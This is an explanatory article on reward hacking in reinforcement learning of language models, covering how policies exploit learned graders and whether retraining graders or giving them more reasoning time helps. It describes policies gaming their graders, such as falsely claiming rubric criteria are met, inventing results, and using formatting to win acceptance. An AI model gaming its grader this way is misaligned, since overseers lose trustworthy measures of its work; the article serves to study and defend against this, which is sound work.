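# Retraining AI Graders During Training or Giving Them More Thinking Time

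## How a policy comes to exploit its grader, and the two remedies

In the reinforcement learning stage of training, a language model, called the policy, writes outputs in answer to prompts. A second model, the grader, scores them, and an update rule makes the policy more likely to produce the kind of output that scored well. This works as long as high scores go to good outputs. But graders make mistakes, and when one gives a bad output a high score, training makes the policy more likely to produce similar ones. An exploit is a kind of output that the grader scores well above its true quality. Reward hacking occurs when exploits raise the score while true quality stalls or falls. When the grader is a learned model, researchers also call this overoptimisation.

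Developers can respond by refreshing the grader, which means updating it during training with newly labelled outputs of the current policy, including exploits. Alternatively, they can leave the grader as it is and use more computation for each verdict, by letting it reason for longer or by combining several verdicts into one.

### The training loop and its graders

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical training loop, run for up to 1,200 steps. For each prompt, the policy writes eight outputs and the grader scores each from 0 to 9. The update rule subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the spread, and raises the probability of the outputs that scored above average. The grader therefore has to distinguish between eight attempts by the same model at the same task, and its ranking errors directly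 affect the update.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts graders by their source of supervision: human preferences, the judgements of another AI model, or a program such as a unit test. All three kinds reduce something complicated to a number, so outputs of very different quality can get the same score. For example, a flawed grader may score a fabricated proof as highly as a valid one.

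The classic grader for open-ended tasks is a reward model, which reads a prompt and an output and returns a score directly, with no written reasoning. The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. To turn pairs into scores they used a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and which RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes as the backbone of reward modelling:

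P(y₀ preferred to y₁, given x) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)))

Here x is the prompt, y₀ and y₁ are two outputs, and R is the reward model's score. An output has a 50% probability of being chosen if the scores are equal, 73% if it leads by one point, and 95% if it leads by three. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters until the formula assigns high probability to the labellers' choices.

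The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten to every score would not change its result. A reward model's score therefore has no meaning by itself, and the data don't determine the score of an output unlike any of those compared. The labels are also noisy, and the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

A reasoning grader is a language model that writes out an assessment before giving a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) contrasts it with a direct grader, which draws its verdict from a distribution that depends on the prompt and the two outputs. A reasoning grader first draws a reasoning trace z, then draws a verdict that depends on the prompt, the outputs and z. Writing the trace lets the grader count words or look for a missing step before it decides. Some graders also use a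 rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt, and score an output by the share of criteria it meets.

### Why a fixed grader becomes less reliable

A fixed grader's weights stay the same throughout training, but its inputs change. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the usual sequence, in which developers collect comparisons between outputs of the starting policy, train a reward model on them, and then optimise the policy against it. Optimisation changes what the policy writes, so before long the reward model is scoring outputs unlike anything in its training data. Its accuracy on the old data is then a poor guide to its accuracy on the new outputs.

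Drift is a more serious problem because training selects for the grader's errors, so they don't stay random. Suppose a grader's errors average out to zero. The outputs with the highest scores will still include some that are there because the grader overrated them, along with those that are there because they are good, and training moves the policy towards both.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest version of this. Let the grader's score be true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then among outputs that score some amount above average, the expected gain in true quality is that amount multiplied by

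Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is real, so true quality still rises whenever the score does. Something else has to go wrong for true quality to fall, and Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to drift. In their example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the reward model learns to reward length. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, past the point where length helps, and the score keeps rising.

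Graders that work from rubrics have the same weakness. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric even when they lacked the derivation the prompt asked for, and the grader could give these responses high marks. By step 600, all eight responses earned full credit in 41% of prompt groups. Within those groups, the rubric score could no longer distinguish good responses from ones that falsely claimed to satisfy the rubric.

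A grader's errors therefore matter most on the outputs it scores highest. A reward model that confuses two mediocre outputs does little harm, because training moves the policy away from both. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on this point. At every training step, it examines the highest-scoring output for each prompt, because an exploit is most likely to be found there. The importance of errors on top-scoring outputs also helps explain why accuracy on a fixed test set, which mostly measures something other than those errors, is a poor guide to how well a grader will train a policy.

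Exploitation of a fixed grader is not inevitable, at least over short runs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compares a fixed grader's scores with an answer key on all 25,600 outputs that a small policy produced over 100 training steps. The average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout. But the questions had checkable answers, and the run was only a twelfth as long as Liu and colleagues' longest. The result shows that a policy can drift some way without finding an exploit, and that distance can be measured.

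### The gold-standard design and its curve

To track how true quality falls during training, researchers have to measure it repeatedly, and human labels are too expensive for that. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a gold-standard judge, a reward model with 6 billion parameters whose scores they treated as the truth. The judge labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring one as better, and the researchers used 90% of those labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one of these smaller models and used the judge only to measure the policy's true quality.

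The small reward model's score went up and kept going up. The gold-standard score rose, levelled off and fell.

Gao and colleagues plotted both against how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The measure is the KL divergence. Take an output that the trained policy has written, divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy, take the logarithm, and average over many outputs. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of zero. A value of 10 (in units called nats) means that the trained policy's outputs are typically some 22,000 times as probable under it as under the model it started from. For small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root, d, behaves more like an ordinary distance. In terms of d, the gold-standard score under reinforcement learning follows

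R(d) = d(α − β log d)

with R set to zero at the start. The easiest way to read this is to divide by d. The average gain per unit of distance is α − β log d. So α is what a unit of distance yields at d = 1, and β says how quickly the yield shrinks as the policy moves further out. At first α dominates and quality rises. The logarithm grows slowly but never stops, and eventually each further step costs more than it brings in.

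Setting the derivative to zero shows that the curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain equals β times that distance. At about 2.7 times the peak distance, the gain has fallen to zero and the policy is no better than when it started. Beyond that point it is worse than when it started, even though the reward model's score is at its highest yet.

Gao and colleagues link α and β to the two mechanisms above. In their interpretation, noise lowers α, because part of the optimisation goes into selecting outputs that the reward model overrates by chance, and failures on unfamiliar outputs raise β. Larger reward models left α almost unchanged and lowered β, which makes the peak higher and moves it further out. More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The formula is an empirical fit, chosen after trying several forms,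 and it must fail when d is very close to zero, where it implies an infinite slope. Different optimisation methods also can't be compared using d. Picking the best of n samples from an untrained policy follows another curve, d(α − βd), and achieves its gains at a far smaller KL divergence.

If distance is the trouble, why not simply charge for it? That is the idea of the KL penalty, which the InstructGPT recipe already included to limit overoptimisation. The policy receives

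R(x, y) − λ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π is the current policy, π₀ the starting one, and λ the price of moving away. In Gao and colleagues' runs the penalty acted like early stopping. The policy halted sooner along the same curve, and at any given distance its true quality was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this may depend on their settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the design with open models and found that a large enough penalty did eliminate overoptimisation of a single reward model, at a significant cost in performance. Liu and colleagues found that a penalty did not prevent reward hacking in their runs. A KL penalty can keep a policy near home, then, but it does nothing to make the grader right about what lies further away.

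The rise and fall also occurs with much bigger models. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold-standard judge and trained direct-score graders of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its labels. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own grader, but the gold-standard judge's scores showed severe reward hacking in all of them by the end. Larger graders delayed the fall and raised the peak.

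*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the most precise answer so far to how much additional data can help. With M comparisons in the grader's training data and a KL divergence of at most K, the attainable gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Letting K rise far beyond log M therefore does not increase the attainable gain unless the developer also adds data. Adding data raises the limit slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in their experiments, raises √log M by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues prove the law in a simplified model and then check it against a gold-standard judge with 70 billion parameters, selecting or reweighting samples from a fixed model without training a policy. Their proof also assumes that the comparison pairs are chosen in advance, without knowing which outputs will matter later.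 Retraining the grader on the policy's own outputs drops that assumption, and they leave adaptive collection to future work.

In every experiment of this kind, the gold-standard judge is itself a model, so a policy can earn higher scores from it without getting better. Gao and colleagues say their design leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. They also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately. But some of Liu and colleagues' later policies learned outputs that fooled the gold-standard judge as well.

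### What each remedy changes

A refresh gives the grader new information, usually by updating its weights. The InstructGPT researchers noted that this could be done by collecting comparisons on the current best policy, training a new reward model, and optimising again, although most of their own comparisons came from earlier, supervised policies. Wolf and colleagues study repeated rounds of this process, training each round's reward model on outputs of the policy it is about to grade, so that outputs that were unfamiliar to the grader become familiar.

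Gao and colleagues' curve gives a rough idea of what this could be worth. Split a journey of length d into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, and assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The final gain is then

d(α − β log d + β log k)

which is β d log k more than a single round delivers. The refresh works entirely against the β term. Whatever noise takes out of α stays lost. Both assumptions are convenient rather than established, and in Wolf and colleagues' experiments overoptimisation shrank over the rounds without disappearing.

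New information can also reach the grader through the text it reads. *OPD Before RL* regrades responses with a revised prompt, which tells the grader to give no credit for mere claims of success and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marks as met. Li and colleagues change the rubric during training. A judge model compares the policy's top-scoring output with a reference answer by GPT-4.1. If it finds an exploit, it rewrites the abused criterion or adds a new one that can cut the whole score to zero. Neither method changes the grader's weights, but a person or a model still has to notice the exploit and write it down.

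More grader inference compute leaves the weights, prompt and rubric unchanged, so it adds no such information. The grader spends longer on each output or returns several verdicts for the trainer to combine. This should help where the grader can find an error in the output but tends to miss it on a quick reading, such as a confident claim with no derivation behind it. It should help much less where the grader's weights cause the misjudgment. For example, a grader that mistakes length for quality will probably still prefer the longer answer after many readings.

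Published comparisons often confound thinking time with training, because reasoning graders are usually trained differently from direct ones. Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning graders on the gold-standard judge's written reasoning but their direct graders only on its scores, so any advantage of the reasoning graders could come from the thinking or from the extra information in their training data. A clean test of more thinking time would keep one grader's weights fixed and vary only the computation per verdict.

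During a training run, a developer can spend money on labels, grader computation, or both. The question is which choice holds off exploitation better, under what conditions, and at what cost.

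## Finding out which kind of grader error is being exploited

The choice between collecting labels and giving the grader more computation depends on which kind of mistake the policy exploits. Some of a grader's mistakes are random, and a second reading would probably give a different verdict. Others recur whenever the grader meets a certain kind of output. Extra verdicts help only with the random mistakes, so it is useful to find out what is raising the scores before choosing a remedy.

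### A model with a bonus and noise

Write a grader's score as

score = q + b + ε

Here q is the output's true quality, b is a bonus that the grader gives to every output of a certain kind, and ε is noise that averages zero and takes a new value at each verdict. The bonus b is zero for an honest answer and positive for an exploit. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) uses much the same three parts to model hiring panels, peer review and juries of language models.

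Averaging n independent verdicts divides the variance of the noise by n and leaves b where it was. Let g be the quality gap between an honest answer and an exploit, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise is normal, the exploit outscores the honest answer with probability

Φ((b − g)√n / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If b is larger than g, raising n pushes this probability towards 100%. If b is smaller, raising n pushes it towards zero.

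This example uses invented numbers. An honest answer has quality 6. An exploit has quality 2 and a bonus of 5, so its scores average 7. The noise in each verdict has a standard deviation of 2. The table shows how often the exploit outscores the honest answer with this bonus and with two smaller ones.

| Bonus | Exploit's average score | One verdict each | 16 verdicts averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 64% | 92% |
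| 4 | 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | 30% | 2% |

With the full bonus of 5, averaging verdicts makes the outcome worse. The honest answer wins 36% of the time with a single noisy verdict, and averaging removes most of those wins, which come from noise. If longer reasoning cuts the bonus to 2.5, averaging favors the honest answer. For that to happen, the bonus has to fall below the quality gap of 6 − 2 = 4. Cutting it from 5 to 4.2 would leave the exploit ahead on average, no matter how many verdicts the developer averaged.

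*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in language models that repeatedly scored their own solutions to maths, coding and puzzle problems. If p is the probability that a wrong solution scores at least as high as a right one, then p = p² + p(1 − p), where p² measures persistent error and p(1 − p) measures how inconsistent the ranking is from run to run. Between 10 and 20 rounds of scoring, the inconsistency fell by 19% to 28%, while the persistent error changed by at most 8%. By extrapolation, persistent error would make up 91% to 99% of the error that remains after very many rounds. The models had not been trained against the grader, so these figures describe ordinary grading mistakes rather than ones a policy has learned to exploit.

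Chance errors also largely cancel during training, even with one verdict per output, because each verdict moves the policy only slightly and there are thousands of updates. An exploit that scores one point higher on average becomes more common with or without extra verdicts. Extra verdicts can speed this up, because the usual update rule divides by the spread of scores within the group. If half of a large group are exploits, averaging 16 verdicts per output shrinks that spread from about 2.1 to 0.7, so the exploit's one-point lead counts for nearly three times as much.

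The example probably overstates the noise. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models repeat 29 comparisons 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority, compared with 36% in the example, even though Yagubyan had chosen closely matched answers. Less noise makes the exploit's lead more reliable. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the exploit would win 76% of the time when each answer received a single verdict.

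The model also simplifies by treating repeated verdicts from one grader as independent and g as constant. Repeated verdicts are rarely independent, and any error that recurs across them belongs in b. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) estimates error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97. The value of g varies because it is the gap in quality between the exploit and the honest answers this policy can write. On a hard prompt where honest attempts only reach quality 4, the gap is 2, and a bonus of 2.5 is enough for the exploit to win again.

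### What a policy learns from each kind of error

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the distinction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer exactly, and deliberately added errors to the checker. Moderate numbers of random errors slowed training, but the models reached about the same accuracy.

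Errors tied to a feature of the output did much more damage. In one version, the checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly". The policy learned to open with that word, kept its arithmetic mostly sound, and stopped improving at 64.3% accuracy. In another version, the checker accepted any output containing "python". The policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. The checker's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of this damage, because a policy that rarely uses the accepted word rarely triggers the error.

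*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies that quotes those accuracy figures, also reports that the policy did not exploit a trigger that earned false credit only half the time. This fits the threshold in the model, because halving how often a bonus is given halves its average size, which can be enough to bring it below the gap.

They conclude more broadly that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate, because a policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. In one study they cover, a Qwen model trained with the rewards inverted on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Random errors are not always harmless, though, as a Llama model in the same study collapsed when rewards were inverted on 30% of questions.

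A bonus also does no harm until the policy finds it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that injects known biases into a grader, which amounts to setting b by hand. Gupta and Joshi report that policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of the eight biases and never exploited the other two.

### What can shrink the bonus

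Longer reasoning can shrink a bonus if the output contains evidence against the exploit and the grader can recognise it. Buvanesh and colleagues give an example. A maths problem asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy certain equations. The answer is 1/576, but many solutions gave 576 because they assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1. When the grader read one of these solutions by itself, it gave 10 out of 10 19 times out of 20, so averaging repeated scores would not have helped. When it scored the same solution in random groups of four, the average fell to 2.60. In one group, the grader noticed that the final answers differed, went back to the problem, and found the unwarranted assumption.

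The grader could therefore catch the error, but it needed a rival answer for comparison, not just more time. Of the 128 solutions in the pool, 45 were correct, so about three in four random groups contained a correct one. Correct answers may be missing when they are most needed, because a policy that has settled on an exploit will fill the whole group with it.

Other exploits leave no error that a grader could find by rereading the response. If a response cites a plausible study that doesn't exist, a grader that doesn't know the literature won't discover this by thinking for longer. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) reports a similar division in ordinary grading, where reasoning helped with maths and code, which need step-by-step checking, but made little difference to factual recall.

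Retraining the grader can still work in these cases if the new data includes correctly labelled examples of the exploit. If the exploit fools the labellers too, the grader will learn to reward it again.

### Re-grading the policy's best outputs

A developer who suspects an exploit only needs to know which of b and g is larger. They can find this out without estimating the two separately, by checking whether bad outputs score higher than good ones on average.

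Developers can start with the outputs that scored highest in recent training, ideally the top one for each prompt. They can check these with something that doesn't depend on the grader, such as an answer key, a program or an expert. If none of these is practical, a panel of models from other families is a reasonable substitute. Buvanesh and colleagues found that two models with nearly the same amount of lasting bias still differed on 13.9% of pairs, so one model can catch some of the other's mistakes. For each output that fails the check, developers can then find one that passes for the same prompt.

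The next step is to discard the original scores. High scores usually include some favourable noise, so they tend to drop on a second reading whatever the grader does. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates this effect for systems that keep their best-scoring candidate. With eight equally good outputs and a noise of 2, the top score is about 2.8 points too high. Anyone who compares the original scores with slower, more careful verdicts will mistakenly attribute that drop to the extra reasoning.

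The next step is to re-grade both outputs in each pair at several levels of effort, keeping the grader's weights, prompt and rubric fixed. A sensible series is one quick verdict, the average of 16 quick verdicts, and verdicts with increasingly long reasoning. The measure at each level is how often the bad output still scores higher than the good one. This is safer than tracking the bad outputs' scores alone, because longer reasoning may lower all scores by the same amount, which has no effect on an update that subtracts the group's average.

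Errors that disappear with averaging were noise. If averaging makes the bad outputs win more often, as in the top row of the table, the bonus exceeds the gap. The runs with longer reasoning then show whether the grader can find the fault by itself. If the bad outputs start losing to the good ones in those runs, more thinking time is worthwhile. If they keep winning at every level of effort, the grader probably needs new information.

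More reasoning can also make a grader less accurate. In *SLMJury* (2026), a small grader's accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 96% to 86% when it reasoned at length, because it followed the student's plausible steps to the wrong answer. The effect also differs between graders. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), more reasoning considerably improved GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts but did not improve Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

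Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) run the independent check throughout training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Every 25 steps, they take the rubric criteria for which the policy has just started to receive credit and ask GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 whether it deserves that credit. They count the credit as wrong only if all three models reject it. On medical questions, the share of this credit that was wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The rise is better evidence of exploitation than a high share alone, because a grader that made mistakes at a steady rate would not produce a rise. The panel could make some of the same mistakes as the grader, and Mahmoud and colleagues treat its judgments as a stronger reference, not as the truth.

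They also found a problem that re-grading with the same rubric could not reveal. After training with the stronger grader, the panel preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's responses on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded responses for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. Even a grader that applies the rubric perfectly will award this bonus, because it comes from the rubric itself. At least part of the independent check should therefore judge the whole response without the rubric.

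### A grader that rewarded formatting

In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Jinyan Su (2026) describes an exploit found by accident. Su trained four models on each of four data mixtures, for 16 runs in all. In one run, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was trained on factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset, while GPT-4o compared its answers with reference answers. Around step 400, the share of its answers that GPT-4o accepted on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, began to jump from about 5% to about 95%. None of the other 15 runs showed a similar jump.

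Su then took a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions from the end of training and searched each response for the reference answer or its significant words. GPT-4o had accepted 31.3% of the responses (about 47), but only 6.7% of the 150 contained the reference. About 40 of the accepted responses lacked it. Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve.

Searching for a string is a crude check because it rejects correct answers that are worded differently and accepts wrong answers that mention the reference. The starting model's responses contained the reference 8.0% of the time, but GPT-4o accepted only 5.3% of them, so the two measures disagree even without an exploit. Rule-based answer checks mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which such checks recognised only 35% to 58% of the correct answers to general science questions.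 Even if Su's search had caught only 35% of the correct answers, the policy's true accuracy would be about 19%, well below 31.3%. In the three other runs that Su tabulates, only one or two accepted responses lacked the reference. The larger limitation is that the method needs a short reference answer, which an essay or a treatment plan doesn't have.

To rule out noise, Su had GPT-4o grade the same responses five more times. The acceptance rate averaged 33.1%, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. At least 95% of responses got the same grade every time, so averaging the grades would have changed almost nothing.

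The bonus seems to have come from formatting. The policy had started writing headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. When Su had GPT-4o add similar structure to the starting model's answers without changing their content, acceptance on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Su argues that the exploiting policy had already found the style the grader accepted most often, and reformatting its HotpotQA answers did lower their acceptance slightly. On SimpleQA, however, reformatting its answers raised acceptance from 31.3% to 41.3%, so the policy had apparently not gained the full bonus. The test also assumes that GPT-4o changed only the formatting.

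Su didn't test longer reasoning. The grader used in training could write at most ten tokens per verdict, so the case shows that there was a bonus but not whether more reasoning would have removed it. It might well have, since the reference answer was in the grader's prompt.

Instead, Su replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one that tells the grader to check only whether the answer means the same as the reference, and has not seen the exploit since. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the exploit had appeared in only one of 16 runs with the old prompt. At that rate, there would be a 36% chance of not seeing it in another 16 runs with the old prompt.

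## Retraining the grader on the policy's own outputs

If a grader still prefers an exploit after reading it carefully, retraining it on the policy's own outputs can supply the information it lacks. Developers can retrain the grader in a few large rounds or in small updates at every training step.

### One round, step by step

Wolf and colleagues set out the large-round version as an algorithm. One round goes like this:

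1. Have the current policy write two outputs for each of a set of prompts.
2. Have a labeller (a person or a stronger model) mark the better output in each pair.
3. Combine the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds, or set the old ones aside.
4. Train a new reward model on the result, from the same initial checkpoint as in every other round.
5. Choose where the policy starts: from the original supervised model, from the latest policy, or from a mixture of the two.
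6. Train the policy against the new reward model with a KL penalty, then go back to step 1.

The first two steps can fail to expose an exploit that appears in nearly every output, because a reward model learns only from the difference between the two outputs in a pair. If the policy puts an invented citation in every answer, both outputs contain one, and the reward model can't learn from the labels that the citation is a fault. When a share q of outputs contains the exploit, the share of pairs in which only one output contains it is 2q(1 − q). That is half of all pairs when q is 50%, but only about 2% when q is 99%. It is therefore better to retrain the grader early, while the policy still produces many outputs without the exploit. A developer who retrains late can pair new outputs with those of an earlier policy.

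The idea is older than chat models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's comparisons of short video clips, and kept collecting comparisons as the agents improved. Agents trained using only comparisons from the start of training did poorly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

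Wolf and colleagues trace the iterated procedure for language models to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic. The Anthropic team's reward models were unreliable at high scores, where they had little training data. The latest policy's outputs mostly scored high, so the team filled the gap by labelling those outputs about once a week. Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) describes weekly batches of comparisons and five successive versions of the chat model, and gives drift in the policy's outputs as the reason for repeating the process.

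### Four rounds against a gold-standard judge

These early projects showed that retraining the grader could work, but they changed many things at once. Wolf and colleagues isolated the main choices by running the loop with small models and a gold-standard judge. The policy had 410 million parameters, the judge had 7 billion, and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in a second set of runs. In each of four rounds, the judge labelled pairs of outputs for 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, the judge scored the policy on 2,000 instructions it had not trained on. All but one of the setups used eight random seeds.

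In the best setup, the reward model's scores moved closer to the judge's with each round, and the policy reached higher quality at the same KL divergence. These gains flattened after the third round. The judge's scores for the first-round policy turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, while fourth-round policies that restarted from the supervised model still scored positively there.

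Some overoptimisation remained even then, and the averages understate it. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full spread of the reward model's scores with the spread of the judge's, after putting both on the same scale. The two agreed best once the policy was writing outputs much like those in the reward model's training data. In every round, they diverged again as the policy's outputs became less like that data. This would be expected if retraining makes the grader accurate on outputs similar to those last sampled from the policy, because the policy then trains for thousands more steps and its outputs change.

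The reward model can train on the newest 1,000 comparisons, on all comparisons so far, or on 1,000 sampled across all rounds. Training on all comparisons worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. The mixed sample came second, slightly ahead of the newest data alone.

By the fourth round, though, the pooled data held four times as many comparisons as either alternative. At equal size, the mixed sample and the newest data differed little, which suggests that pooling helps mostly by providing more data and only a little by retaining old outputs. Comparing the first-round reward model with a fourth-round one trained only on the newest data best isolates the value of refreshing, because both used 1,000 comparisons. The later model held up much better at high KL divergence, but its setup was the only one run with just four seeds.

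A developer with a fixed budget would want to know whether 4,000 labels help more when spread over four rounds than when all used at the start. Wolf and colleagues don't answer this, because they compare later rounds with a first round that had a quarter of the labels. Bai and colleagues held the number of comparisons equal, and people preferred the policy whose reward model had trained partly on recent outputs.

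**Combining old reward models.** Instead of pooling data, developers can keep the earlier reward models and average their scores, take the lowest score, or average their weights into a single model. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the weights did about as well as using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the pooled-data result by the fourth round. Both score-based methods require running every reward model trained so far for each verdict, while averaging the weights leaves only one model to run.

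Restarting the policy from the supervised model was the most reliable choice, and continuing from the latest policy was the worst. The continued policies had already overoptimised in the first round, did so again in the second, and on average did not get back above zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety, because so much optimisation had left few differences between the policy's outputs for the new reward model to judge.

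The intermediate option starts each round from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final weights. Its results improved steadily from round to round and were better with larger reward models, but it couldn't recover the seeds that had badly overoptimised.

This result casts doubt on the rough estimate that k rounds yield an extra β d log k. The estimate applies to a policy that continues from where it stopped, and that option failed. A policy that has lost its variety would also learn more slowly than a new one, so α and β would change. Developers who want to keep a policy's progress therefore need to stop each round before true quality falls. Restarting is safer, but it discards the last round's policy training and limits the policy to what one run from the supervised model can reach.

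The ranking of the options is probably some guide to how they would compare in large models, because it follows from how the loop works. Gao and colleagues also found that the policy's size made little difference to the shape of the overoptimisation curve. The size of the gains is a less reliable guide. A first round with 1,000 comparisons may be an unusually weak baseline, since Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 to do much better than chance. A policy with 410 million parameters is also unlikely to produce the kind of persuasive false argument that a modern policy can.

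The most important limit of the experiment is that the same judge supplied the labels and measured the result. The experiment therefore shows how well retraining makes the grader agree with that judge, but not what happens when the judge is wrong.

### How quickly graders go out of date

A grader can lose accuracy even when no policy is training against it, because the models whose outputs it grades have changed. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this with olympiad-style maths problems. They sorted nine models into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They then trained reasoning graders to pick the correct solution from a pair written by the same model, one right and one wrong.

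Combining three base models with three training methods gave nine graders for each group. All nine graders trained on the weaker group's solutions were less accurate on the stronger group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining from scratch on the stronger group's solutions improved accuracy on them in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

The older graders were less accurate on the stronger group's solutions because they had not been trained on similar ones, not because stronger models make subtler mistakes. Eight of the nine retrained graders were more accurate on the stronger group's solutions than on the weaker group's, so those solutions were not inherently harder to judge.

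Singh and colleagues also found that graders did better on questions from their own training set, even when the solutions were new. In 17 of 18 comparisons, accuracy was 2.1 to 10.2 points lower on unseen questions. This is a reason to label outputs for the prompts that the policy is training on. Wolf and colleagues kept the grader's training prompts separate from the policy's, so they may have missed part of the benefit.

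No policy in this study was searching for the graders' mistakes, so the average loss of a few points came from drift alone. Accuracy could fall much further on outputs that a policy has learned to exploit.

### Updating the grader at every step

Retraining the grader in large rounds gives the policy thousands of steps to exploit each version. Joint training updates both models throughout the run, so the policy has almost no time to exploit one version before it changes.

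*Cooper* (2025) retrains the grader on the policy's outputs for questions with known answers. The policy trains as usual, except that the reward model is given the reference answer when it scores a response. The reward model then takes a training step on responses that a rule-based check marked correct, along with incorrect ones for contrast. Because such checks rarely accept a wrong answer, the responses they accept can be used to train a more flexible grader without introducing many errors.

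Moonshot AI describes a related method in its 2025 report on Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. The model grades its own open-ended outputs against rubrics, and the developers keep updating the grader with results from tasks that a program can check. They hope the accuracy it learns on these tasks carries over to open-ended ones, which have no comparable check to correct the grader.

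The most informative experiments on joint training are in *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which splits the grader into a critic that trains along with the policy and a validator that doesn't. When the policy writes a biography, the critic picks out one claim as likely false, and the validator checks it against Wikipedia. The critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0 if the claim is false, and the reverse if it is true. For code, the critic proposes a test case that the program might fail.

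The critic only selects which claim to check. It can't approve a bad output that seems convincing, because the validator judges whether the claim is correct. Checking one claim also takes much less work than checking all of them. When an 8-billion-parameter policy wrote eight-sentence biographies, this method raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. A rival method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. A fixed reward model reached 72.3%.

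To see whether the critic needs to keep learning, Wu and colleagues froze it in one set of runs. In another, they replaced the validator's answers with random ones. These figures are for a 4-billion-parameter policy, averaged over biographies of people it had not trained on:

| Setup | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Critic keeps training | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |
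| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Random validator answers | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |

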